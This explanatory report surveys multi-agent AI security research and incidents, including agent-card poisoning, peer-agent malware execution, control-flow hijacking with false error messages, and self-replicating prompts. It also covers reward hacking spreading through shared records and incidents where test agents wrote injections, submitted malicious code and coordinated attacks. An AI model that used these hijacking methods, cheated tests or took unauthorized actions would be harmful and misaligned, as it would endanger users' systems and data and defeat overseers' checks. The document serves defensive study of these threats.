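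The attacker first has to become the victim's partner, and A2A's agent cards offer some ways to do that. The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025) reports that Trustwave SpiderLabs, a security research team, found a way for a rogue agent to get all requests routed to it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes research in which the card itself was the attack, so the harm begins before the two agents have exchanged a message. If software pastes a card straight into a model's context, the model can treat the description as an instruction, and the user's data can end up with the attacker.

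Unit 42's main recommendation is to require human approval for sensitive actions. The request for approval would appear in a part of the application that no model can write to, or be sent separately as a notification to the user's phone. This would be a hard boundary for the share purchase, because code would hold the trade until the customer answered.

Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message from the partner with the user's original request and ending the session if the topics diverge. This check might catch a share purchase during a news search. The clarifying questions would be harder to catch, since a real research assistant might well ask what the customer already owns.

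A simpler precaution is not to let any agent that talks to outsiders make trades. A separate agent with no access to the portfolio or the trading tool could have fetched the news, so the hostile partner would have had little to steal and no way to buy anything. But if that agent could ask the financial assistant for help, the risk would return, because the partner could use it to pass requests to the assistant.

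### What A2A and MCP do and do not verify

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, explain that A2A identifies agents with established methods such as signed tokens and OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program gain limited access without sharing a password. According to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, A2A supports signed agent cards but does not enforce them, and there is no central registry of agents, so a bad actor can imitate another agent's card.

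Suppose the two agents in Unit 42's share purchase had used every one of these protections correctly.

| Question | What could answer it in A2A | Result for the research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is speaking? | Credentials and signed tokens | Passes, since it uses its own name |
| Who published its description? | A signed agent card | Passes, since the card is its own |
| Are its intentions honest? | Nothing | Unchecked |
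| Did the customer want this request? | Nothing | Unchecked |

The research assistant was not impersonating anyone, so checking its identity could not reveal the problem. Identity checks would still help against an impostor, as in Mohiuddin's chain from A2A to MCP, and they would let a company cut off a partner after an attack. Unit 42 adds that signed cards leave a record for investigators. To learn whether the customer wanted the shares, the financial assistant would need confirmation from the customer, such as a signed approval for that purchase.

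Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has an identity layer that lets agents authenticate each other without a central authority and encrypts their messages end to end. Agora lets agents negotiate the format of their communication, and its published design assumes that everyone cooperates. ANP could help agents from many companies verify each other's identities without a shared registry, but a hostile agent can still have a genuine identity.

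Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identify three gaps in MCP's design. A server can claim any permissions, because nothing verifies which ones it is entitled to. A server could also send prompts to the application's model without proof of where they came from. And when one application connects to several servers, trust in one can spread to the others. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often a request meant for one provider's tool runs another provider's tool instead. That can happen because MCP does not require a check that ties a tool to its provider.

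A major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 fixed part of this problem. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the revision requires a newer version of OAuth and removes server-initiated prompts, which appears to close the gap over where those prompts come from. Servers no longer have to remember a session. The client keeps the record of a task's progress, and Akamai warns that an attacker who tampers with that record could hijack the task or access data without permission.

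Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision also moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. A company that connects servers from five vendors would then depend on five separate teams to validate what its agents send, and may be unable to inspect those teams' code.

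## Laboratory tests of whether agents obey other agents

In nearly every case so far, a harmful chain succeeded because one system carried out another's request. Those demonstrations came with almost no success rates, but two laboratory experiments from 2025 provide some. One tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command from a person will run it for another agent. The other, by Triedman and colleagues, measured how often a group of agents acts on a stranger's text after one of them has passed it on as its own report.

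### One command, three routes

The deference experiment appeared in July 2025, and a later revision covers 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Each model worked as an agent that could run commands on an isolated Linux machine. The researchers tried to get the model to install malware that gives an outsider control of the machine, and they counted an attempt as successful only if the malware ran.

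The command reached the model in one of three ways:

- A user's message told the agent to run it.
- A user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked for the answer in a collection of documents. One document contained the command in hidden text.
- A first agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the tool.

| Route | Models that ran it, first version | Models that ran it, revised version | Share of single attempts, revised version |
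|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 7 of 17 | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

The two versions differ mainly because the researchers changed their test method. The first version reports one result per model and route. For the revision, they combined two messages with three forms of the command to make six variants, and counted a model as vulnerable if any variant worked. They apparently tried each variant once per model, which gives 108 attempts per route.

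The revised paper's main finding is that all 18 models complied with a peer agent. One of the six attack variants worked on every model when it came through a peer. The user also got the expected answer each time, so nothing in the reply would have revealed the attack.

### Do models trust agents more than people?

The researchers conclude that models will run a command for a peer AI that they refuse to run for a user. They suggest that safety training has focused on conversations with people and neglected requests from other AI systems. The evidence looked strong in the first version, where eight models that had refused the user ran the command for a peer and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

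The revised results support the conclusion much less. Llama 4 is now the only model that refused the user every time and then complied with a peer. Across all individual attempts, the compliance rate was about seven percentage points higher for the peer than for the user. Claude Opus 4 ran the command in two of six attempts for the user and five of six for the peer, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from one to four. Five other models complied slightly less often with the peer. Six attempts per model are too few to say much about any one of them, but the pattern suggests that having a peer make the request made the most difference for models that were good at refusing users.

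Even for those models, the wording changed along with the sender. The user's message surrounded the command with text pressing the model to act at once or to disregard what it knew. In the peer route, that text was aimed at the first agent, and the second agent received only the command. A model that refuses a message because it reads like an attack might accept the command alone from any sender.

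The second agent's system prompt also described running commands for other agents as its job, stating that they would invoke it "to complete specific operations". The prompt for the direct route stated that users' requests might contain commands. Both prompts included an instruction to work securely, but the peer's request looked like an assigned task, much as the refund request does to the retailer's billing agent.

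The experiment needed one more condition, in which a person sends the bare command to an agent with the same instructions. If models ran the command as often for the person, its wording and the agent's instructions would be enough to explain the result. If they ran it much less often, the researchers' conclusion that models trust other agents more would hold.

The experiment may also understate how readily the second agent obeyed, because some attempts could have failed when the first agent didn't pass the command on. With Llama 3.3 70B, the poisoned document never worked on a single agent, but the two-agent version ran the malware in five of six attempts. Dividing the job may have made each agent more likely to comply, since the first only had to forward text and the second never saw the document.

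A smaller test in the same paper had the opposite result. The researchers replaced the general command tool with one meant only to check whether another computer responds. All three models tested could still be made to run the malware by a user's message or a poisoned document, but none ran it when a peer agent asked. The receiving agent took the computer's address from the peer's request and ignored the rest. When the researchers supplied a file-search tool that can also run commands, the peer attack again worked on all three models.

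The researchers sum up the problem as "capability implies permission", meaning that a model tends to do whatever its tools allow. This explanation fits the results of the smaller test better than the idea that models generally trust other agents. Developers could train models to be more suspicious if the problem is deference to other agents as such. But if models are just doing assigned work, more suspicion would also make them refuse legitimate work, and the receiving agent would need outside proof that a person had authorized the request.

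### Keeping the words the same

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, used the kind of control that the malware experiment lacked, but did not include a peer agent. They gave ten open-weight models identically worded malicious instructions and changed only where the instructions appeared. They also separated the effect of location from the effect of having tools.

When the instruction was in the user's message, giving models tools raised compliance from 24.3% to 52.5% among those their makers promote for agent work, and from 54.0% to 77.7% among the others. Qwen3 Next 80B went from 16% to 84%. Some of the increase may come from differences in scoring, because an AI judge assessed many of the replies without tools, while ordinary code checked the tool calls. Still, someone who compares a chatbot that refuses a person with an agent that obeys another agent could easily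 mistake the effect of tools for an effect of trust.

Syed and Yasaei then kept the tools the same and moved the instruction from the user's message into a tool's description. Compliance fell by an average of 12 percentage points among the agent models and 36 among the others, so the user's message generally had more influence. Instructions in a tool's output worked only 6.7% of the time on the agent models and 16.7% on the others, compared with 53.3% and 46.0% for instructions in a tool's description. The output and description figures come from different sets of cases, so this comparison is less closely matched than those in the rest of the study.

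The location matters because software can present another agent's request in any of these places. Coding assistants commonly return a helper's report as tool output, while the A2A sample client that Ghumare prints sends an agent's request under the "user" role. If Syed and Yasaei's results apply to these systems, the same model could ignore an instruction in the first case and follow it in the second, so there may be no single answer to whether models defer to agents.

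An agent's assigned role can also affect whether it complies. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make unsafe requests of another and varied only which of them had the higher status. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. An orchestrator normally has this kind of status over the agents it directs. But the requests came from a set that includes mild ones, such as asking for a dirty joke, and the agents only produced text, so the result may not apply to agents told to run malware.

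An agent's past behavior also affects how much other agents trust it. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game in which checking a teammate's work cost coins. They worked with a scripted teammate whose reliability the researchers controlled. The four more capable models reduced their checks on a reliable teammate by about 60–85%. Reducing checks was often sensible, since the model that formed trust fastest won every scenario with an unreliable teammate. But an attacker could exploit this trust by having an agent behave well until the others stopped checking. When the teammate failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro mostly checked that teammate, while Claude Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team.

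How much agents defer to one another can also depend partly on a trust level that developers set. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assigned a trust value to the relationship between agents and measured how much information they exposed across 1,488 chains of interaction. Exposure rose with the trust value. In some scenarios it went from no runs at the lowest setting to every run at the highest, though in at least one it stayed at zero at every setting.

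### Control-flow hijacking

The attack that Triedman and colleagues studied exploits the way agents report problems to each other, and it needs no hostile agent to give orders. An agent that reads a file returns the file's contents, which the researchers call data, and metadata, such as an error message or a note that the task is finished. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent acts next, and this sequence of decisions is the system's control flow.

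In control-flow hijacking, an attacker writes content that looks like metadata, such as a false error message stating that a file can be opened only by running it as a program. The orchestrator looks for a way around the error, as it would with a real one. It then tells the code-running agent, in its own words, to run the file, with no sign that the attacker suggested it.

The researchers tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, and Crew AI and MetaGPT in their standard arrangements. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. They ran each combination 60 times, ten for each pairing of three false error messages with two wordings of the user's request. The harmful code usually opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine.

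They also asked the systems directly to run harmful code. The table compares those results with the results of hijacking Magentic-One, one of the AutoGen arrangements, through a web page.

| Model | Refused the user's direct request | Ran harmful code at the user's request | Ran harmful code after reading the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 6% | 88% |
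| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 33% |

The direct-request figures are averages across all the arrangements, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the two OpenAI models almost never ran the code when a user asked for it and often ran it after a hijack. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not show this difference, because it already ran the code on request.

The web-page attack worked even when no orchestrator chose which agent acted next. In AutoGen's round-robin arrangement, where agents act in a fixed order, it succeeded in 60–100% of runs, depending on the model. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, which may have been enough for the false error to influence the next agent.

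Success rates varied widely with the form of the planted content. A malicious file already on the user's machine worked in 58–77% of runs on AutoGen and Crew AI but only 3% on MetaGPT. A web page that contained both the false message and the harmful code worked in about a fifth of runs on AutoGen. A screenshot of the message, with no readable text on the page, worked in 27–36%. The researchers also got Crew AI to send out a user's personal details in 3–65% of runs. This happened more often with GPT-4o as orchestrator than with the smaller model, probably because the more capable model was better at completing the several steps that the theft required.

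The systems handled similar harmless tasks 86–100% of the time. The researchers call control-flow hijacking a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection, because older prompt injections had almost always failed on these systems. That claim is too strong, since the planted file does contain an instruction to run it, presented as part of an error message. A standard injection template is also a weak test, because models may have learned to recognize it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that adapted its methods to each goal. Agents built with Google's ADK failed 55.7% of the time when the attack came through content or tools, and Claude Code, the most robust agent tested, failed about a quarter of the time.

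The experiment shows that groups of agents were easy to hijack with a false error message. But its baselines did not include giving the same message to a single agent that could both read files and run code, so it is unclear how much of the danger came from having several agents and how much from the message being convincing.

### How a refusal gets lost

In one run on Crew AI, a user asked what was in a file, and the system carried out an action that one of its agents had declined to take.

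1. The manager, which is Crew AI's orchestrator, sent the file-reading agent to look.
2. The file contained a false error message claiming that only the code-running agent could open it, by running it.
3. The code-running agent reasoned that this could be a security risk. It made up some harmless contents and worked with those.
4. The system compared the result with the user's request, found that it had not obtained the real contents, and read the malicious file again.
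5. The manager told the code-running agent to run the file and described this as necessary for reading it.
6. After a further failed attempt, the system ran the file, and the attacker gained access.

The code-running agent had judged the danger correctly, but the rest of the system saw only an unfinished task. The manager's job as orchestrator was to get tasks finished, so it tried again, without knowing that the earlier attempt had stopped for a good reason. In several other Crew AI runs, a coding agent recognized the harmful code and wrote warnings beside it, but then reported success. After seeing that report, the orchestrator ordered the agent to run the code.

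In these systems, a refusal was only a message, and the orchestrator could work around it. If ordinary code had blocked the code-running agent from executing any file from an outside source, the orchestrator could not have gotten such a file run by asking repeatedly. A developer could also make a safety refusal pause the task until a person reviews it, though the system would then have to distinguish these refusals from ordinary failures.

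A hijack can begin even if the user never mentions the malicious file. In one AutoGen run, the user asked about a harmless file that was in the same folder as several attack files. After finishing the task, the system explored the folder, opened one of the attack files and ran it.

### Prompts that copy themselves

In earlier attacks, the attacker's text spread through the system unchanged. In *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, the planted text contains an instruction for each agent to repeat it in its output, so the next agent reads it too. According to Triedman and colleagues, these prompts led groups of agents running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Other researchers built a version that spread between AI email assistants and extracted confidential data. They also wrote a filter that compared each new email with the earlier ones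 in the thread.

Defenders who know what to look for can search messages for the repeated text that a self-copying prompt leaves. Control-flow hijacking is harder to detect this way, because the orchestrator rewrites the request as its own order. Harmful behavior can also spread without any planted text, as when one agent copies another's cheating.

### What current models do

The published success rates for both 2025 experiments all come from models that their makers have since replaced. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on current models, where the rates could be higher or lower. Newer models may recognize the planted messages, but Chen and colleagues' results show that a better attacker can still succeed against recent agents.

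The closest recent test covers beliefs, not harmful commands. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol. They gave each product a question with two possible answers and a folder of records about a fictional event. The folder held the genuine record and at least one forgery, identifiable by its date and a missing catalog line. The main model either searched the folder itself or had to rely on a helper agent's report.

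| Product and forgery | Main model alone | With a weaker helper | With an equally strong helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a supposed expert | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 | not tested |
| Codex, note by a supposed expert | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
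| Codex, correction notice | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 | not tested |

The numbers show wrong answers. According to the paper's abstract, strong models searching alone made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but this is true only for some of the forgeries. Codex alone accepted the correction notice 172 times out of 180. When the main model did catch the forgery alone, adding a weaker helper often led it to accept the forgery. An equally strong helper did not have this effect, so delegation alone was not enough to cause the errors.

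The helpers' reports suggest how the error got through. When Opus 5 read the several forgeries itself, it mentioned the missing catalog line every time. The weaker helper mentioned it in only 96 of 180 reports. The main model gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports, compared with 54 of the 84 that left the line out. Wang and Mannby did not control what the helpers omitted, so this is a correlation, and with a different forgery the same omission did not predict errors. Still, the warning sign often failed to reach the main model, as happened with the coding agents' warnings on Crew AI.

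Wang and Mannby also tested how far a model relies on a colleague when it has no other evidence. In a simulation, five strong models had to answer from a report written by a worker that an attacker had misled. They repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the researchers added the original record, none of the five made an error. The first result does not necessarily show blind trust, because a model with one report and two possible answers has little reason to pick the answer the report rejects. The second result shows that the models could judge the evidence well once they had it.

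Models were also more likely to adopt a false report when it came as a helper's tool result (85% of the time) than when the same report came as a message from a peer (46%, from only 39 attempts). Bare claims from a peer had even less effect on strong models. When the source was withheld, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed a correct answer because a peer disagreed, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so once in 180 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 133 times. When the models could see the source, only the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, out of 13 models tested, changed its answer.

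This is compatible with Syed and Yasaei's finding that models seldom obey text in a tool's output, because Syed and Yasaei planted instructions, while Wang and Mannby planted facts. Models also resisted explicit instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. A model can ignore an order in a helper's report and still treat the report's claims as true. In the refund example, a helper's report that a manager has already approved the payment might therefore be more dangerous to the retailer than a message telling the billing agent to pay. Control-flow hijacking exploits the same weakness with false error messages that make a harmful action look like the sensible response to a fact.

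This interpretation still needs a test with real actions. Answering a question about a fictional record has no real consequences, and models may check more carefully before spending money or running code. Wang and Mannby report that their attack did not carry over to a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search. They also designed the forgeries so that only a careful reader would notice them, and repeated trials of the same question gave different results 13% of the time.

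*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested agents that could take actions. It reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system, compared with 16% for a user's attempts to redefine the task midway. The attacks differed in more than their route, so this comparison, like the malware experiment, doesn't isolate the effect of the route.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes one run in which a user spent two sessions getting an agent system to store a rule and then widen it to skip permission checks. In a third session, the user asked for a protected system file. One of the helper agents was working toward the attacker's goal. The helper assigned to check the rule had confirmed its wording without considering its effect on security. But the orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Sol, asked two helpers to assess the final request before acting, and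 it did not open the file.

In another run from the same paper, the orchestrator gave the safer of two helpers only enough access to describe the system's settings. It gave the other helper, which was following poisoned guidance, all the access it needed to write that guidance into permanent files. The orchestrator set these permissions before it saw either helper's answer, so when it could compare their advice, only the helper with the bad advice was able to act.

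## Agents that pass on harmful behavior without a planted instruction

The malware and hijacking experiments both began with an attacker's text. But agents also read each other's messages, notes and code during ordinary work, and one can pick up a harmful practice from another without being asked to.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, memory files and a computer's command line. Each agent had a human owner and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. People and agents talked on Discord, a chat service. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

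The paper has eleven main case studies and five more in which an attack failed or the agents did better than expected. Many involve only one agent and one person. In the cases below, one agent sent messages to another.

| What one agent sent another | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a rulebook that an outsider could edit | Researcher acting as an attacker | Ash gave the link to Jarvis |
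| Emails meant to cause a shutdown | The same researcher | Ash tried to get Flux to shut down |
| Replies in an endless exchange | Researcher trying to waste the owner's resources | Ash and Flux continued for about an hour, then stopped by themselves |
| A method for downloading research papers | People prompted the lesson, and nobody was hostile | Mira adapted Doug's method until it worked |
| A warning about a researcher's requests | Researcher probing both agents, but nobody prompted the warning | Mira said it would stop complying |
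| Agreement that an email was fraudulent | Researcher posing as the owner | Doug and Mira both refused the request |

The rulebook began as a "constitution" for managing the Discord server, which a researcher persuaded Ash to help write. Ash's memory file linked to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including one when Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until it complied. Up to this point, the attack was ordinary indirect prompt injection. But Ash then shared the link with Jarvis without any instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document. This gave the researcher a possible way to control a second agent. The case study does not describe Jarvis following the rules, and it calls the emails to Flux an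 attempt.

Another researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a disguised message that would have led other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the message, recognized its purpose and refused to pass it on.

Doug's warning went further and changed what another agent said it would do. A researcher had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and told Mira that the researcher was using the same social-engineering pattern on both of them. Mira then said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files, so the new policy may have ended with the conversation.

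Agreement between agents can also give false assurance. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, and each counted the other's refusal as confirmation. But they had checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the researcher had claimed was compromised. If the warning had been true, the impostor would have answered, and both agents would have wrongly dismissed the warning.

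The study's abstract lists "cross-agent propagation of unsafe practices" among its findings. The study's clearest example is the rulebook, which started with planted text. In the only exchange in the table without a hostile person, the agents passed on something useful. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often failures occur, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. Their cases show that agents can influence each other in both harmful and useful ways, but they don't show harm spreading without an attacker.

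### A cheat in the team's record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested that possibility in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents solved programming problems that came with tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. For example, if a test for an addition program expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, an honest agent submits a correct program, which fails that test, or reports the fault, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 for that input. Agents were instructed not to cheat in this way, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish.

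In the team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed, so the record listed cheats as accepted and correct programs as rejected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The first cheat did not necessarily cause the others. Cheating apparently arose naturally in these teams, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have independently led its teammates to cheat too.

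The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time. Agents in the compared groups ran on the same model, worked on the same problems and had no say in who their teammates were. In a study of people, cheats might seek each other out, which would make cheating look contagious when it was not. Vaid also fixed the sample size, the main outcome and the predictions before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. In one experiment, the record contained between zero and three accepted cheats, with 78 agents in each group:

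| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example produced most of the effect. Many agents also cheated without any example (44%, first row). Vaid traced much of this to a sentence in the team instructions, where the operator had written that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents with an empty team record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

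Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's other models, because Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid tested six commercial models, five of them from OpenAI, but GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for about four-fifths of the 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

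### Rejection and spread

Labeling a cheat as rejected in the record reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record first showed the cheat as accepted and then added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. The experiment apparently had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated regardless. Still, catching nearly every cheat does not contain the problem if the rejected code remains where other agents will read it.

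The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels showing which code had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

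That growth happened on only one of the two problems used. On the other, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. A cheat that can spread through hundreds of agents on one task may not spread on another, and two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task might remove much of the carry-over, but new agents would still see any cheats in a record they all open.

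### How an example differs from an instruction

An agent that sees an example of harmful behavior, rather than an instruction, has to infer that it could do the same. In Vaid's chat experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the record contained an unlabeled cheat, and 53 of 84 cheated when the cheater also posted a message recommending the approach. The recommendation did not increase cheating, but the agents did respond to the chat, since a warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Similarly, Wang and Mannby's models resisted explicit instructions but often accepted a false fact from a helper.

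Vaid offers two explanations for why an example has this effect. The accepted label may work as permission, since agents often cited it in their reasoning and copied less without it. Or the record may supply a method, since every correct program had failed the faulty test and the cheat was code that worked. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which favors the second explanation. An experiment with lone agents favors it too. Showing them a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. Both explanations probably apply, but they don't cover everything, because agents that saw six honest teammates fail, with no cheat in view, cheated 14% of the time, while none with an empty record did.

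Several defenses against planted text would do little here. A filter that looks for injected commands would find only a teammate's code, and a provenance record would correctly attribute that code to the teammate. The agent would also pass a permissions check, since it is allowed to submit its own work.

Copying becomes escalation when the second agent has more power than the first. The retailer's mail agent does little harm if it answers delivery questions without confirming who is asking. If the billing agent copied that shortcut when issuing refunds, it could cost money. Strictly speaking, Vaid's agents did not escalate anything, because the first agent had already cheated and the second did nothing that the first could not or would not do. The agents all had the same tools, so the experiments do not show whether a more powerful agent would be as ready to copy a weaker one.

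Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents cannot tailor their code to them. This would prevent cheats from being labeled as accepted, provided the hidden tests are correct. Another remedy would be to delete rejected cheats from the shared record, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

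### A model that wrote its own injections

In July 2026 a model under test tried to get other AI systems to act for it, although nobody had planted text to make it do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

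In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. Willison (2026), drawing on AISI's technical report, describes two examples. One was a bug report with hidden text aimed at coding agents. The other was a message, made to look like a bot's, telling the next AI agent that the malicious change was approved and waiting to be merged. Like Triedman and colleagues' false error messages, the second example gave false information rather than an order.

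Mythos 5 was thus a calling agent that had adopted a harmful plan to complete its assigned task. If an agent $a$ has open internet access, the set $R(a)$ defined earlier includes any agent that will act on public text. The ADK repository's triage agent would have been one of them.

AISI describes the injections as attempts and found no evidence of real-world harm. Interactions between the test agents came closer to success. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, even though the runs were separate.

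AISI had created unusual conditions by enabling internet access and disabling the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Confusion might explain the first result, but it is a less likely explanation for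 the second. The researchers found similar behavior in models from other companies.

### What carries over to ordinary deployments

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which leaves open how often agents would start cheating on their own. One did so at Google DeepMind, which had set 100 agents to prove mathematical conjectures, with software checking each proof. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid writes that some agents reported the cheating but lacked the tools to stop it.

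Peer behavior also seems to have contributed to a real attack. OpenAI's researchers disclosed in August 2026 that a group of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, coordinating through a hidden message board they had set up. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that one agent cited its peers' participation in its reasoning as grounds to continue. Agents also used attack methods that others had posted. Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged misconduct more than it created it. OpenAI had disabled its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

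Most companies do not run agents the way Vaid's experiments did. They usually keep the makers' safeguards on, and their agents seldom face a task they cannot finish honestly. If the tests are right, a correct program passes, so an agent has no reason to copy a cheat. The experiments' rates are therefore probably much too high as a forecast for routine programming.

The arrangement that let the cheats spread is common, however. Software teams often check code automatically, keep what passes in a shared repository and let the next agent learn from it. Faulty tests are common too. A company that uses several agents could measure its own exposure by putting a known bad shortcut into a copy of its repository, marking it as accepted and counting how many agents adopt it. The trial should include a harder task with a faulty test, because agents may copy the shortcut there even if they don't on easy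 work.

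## Multi-CaMeL: tracking where an instruction came from across several agents

In most of the planted-text attacks, the second agent received a stranger's words as a request from a trusted system. It might have refused if it had known where the request came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that tracks this information within one agent. Multi-CaMeL, published in October 2026, extends the tracking to agents that give each other work.

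### How CaMeL protects one agent

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but does not receive the tools' output. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools, so it cannot send money even if a malicious email contains an instruction to do so.

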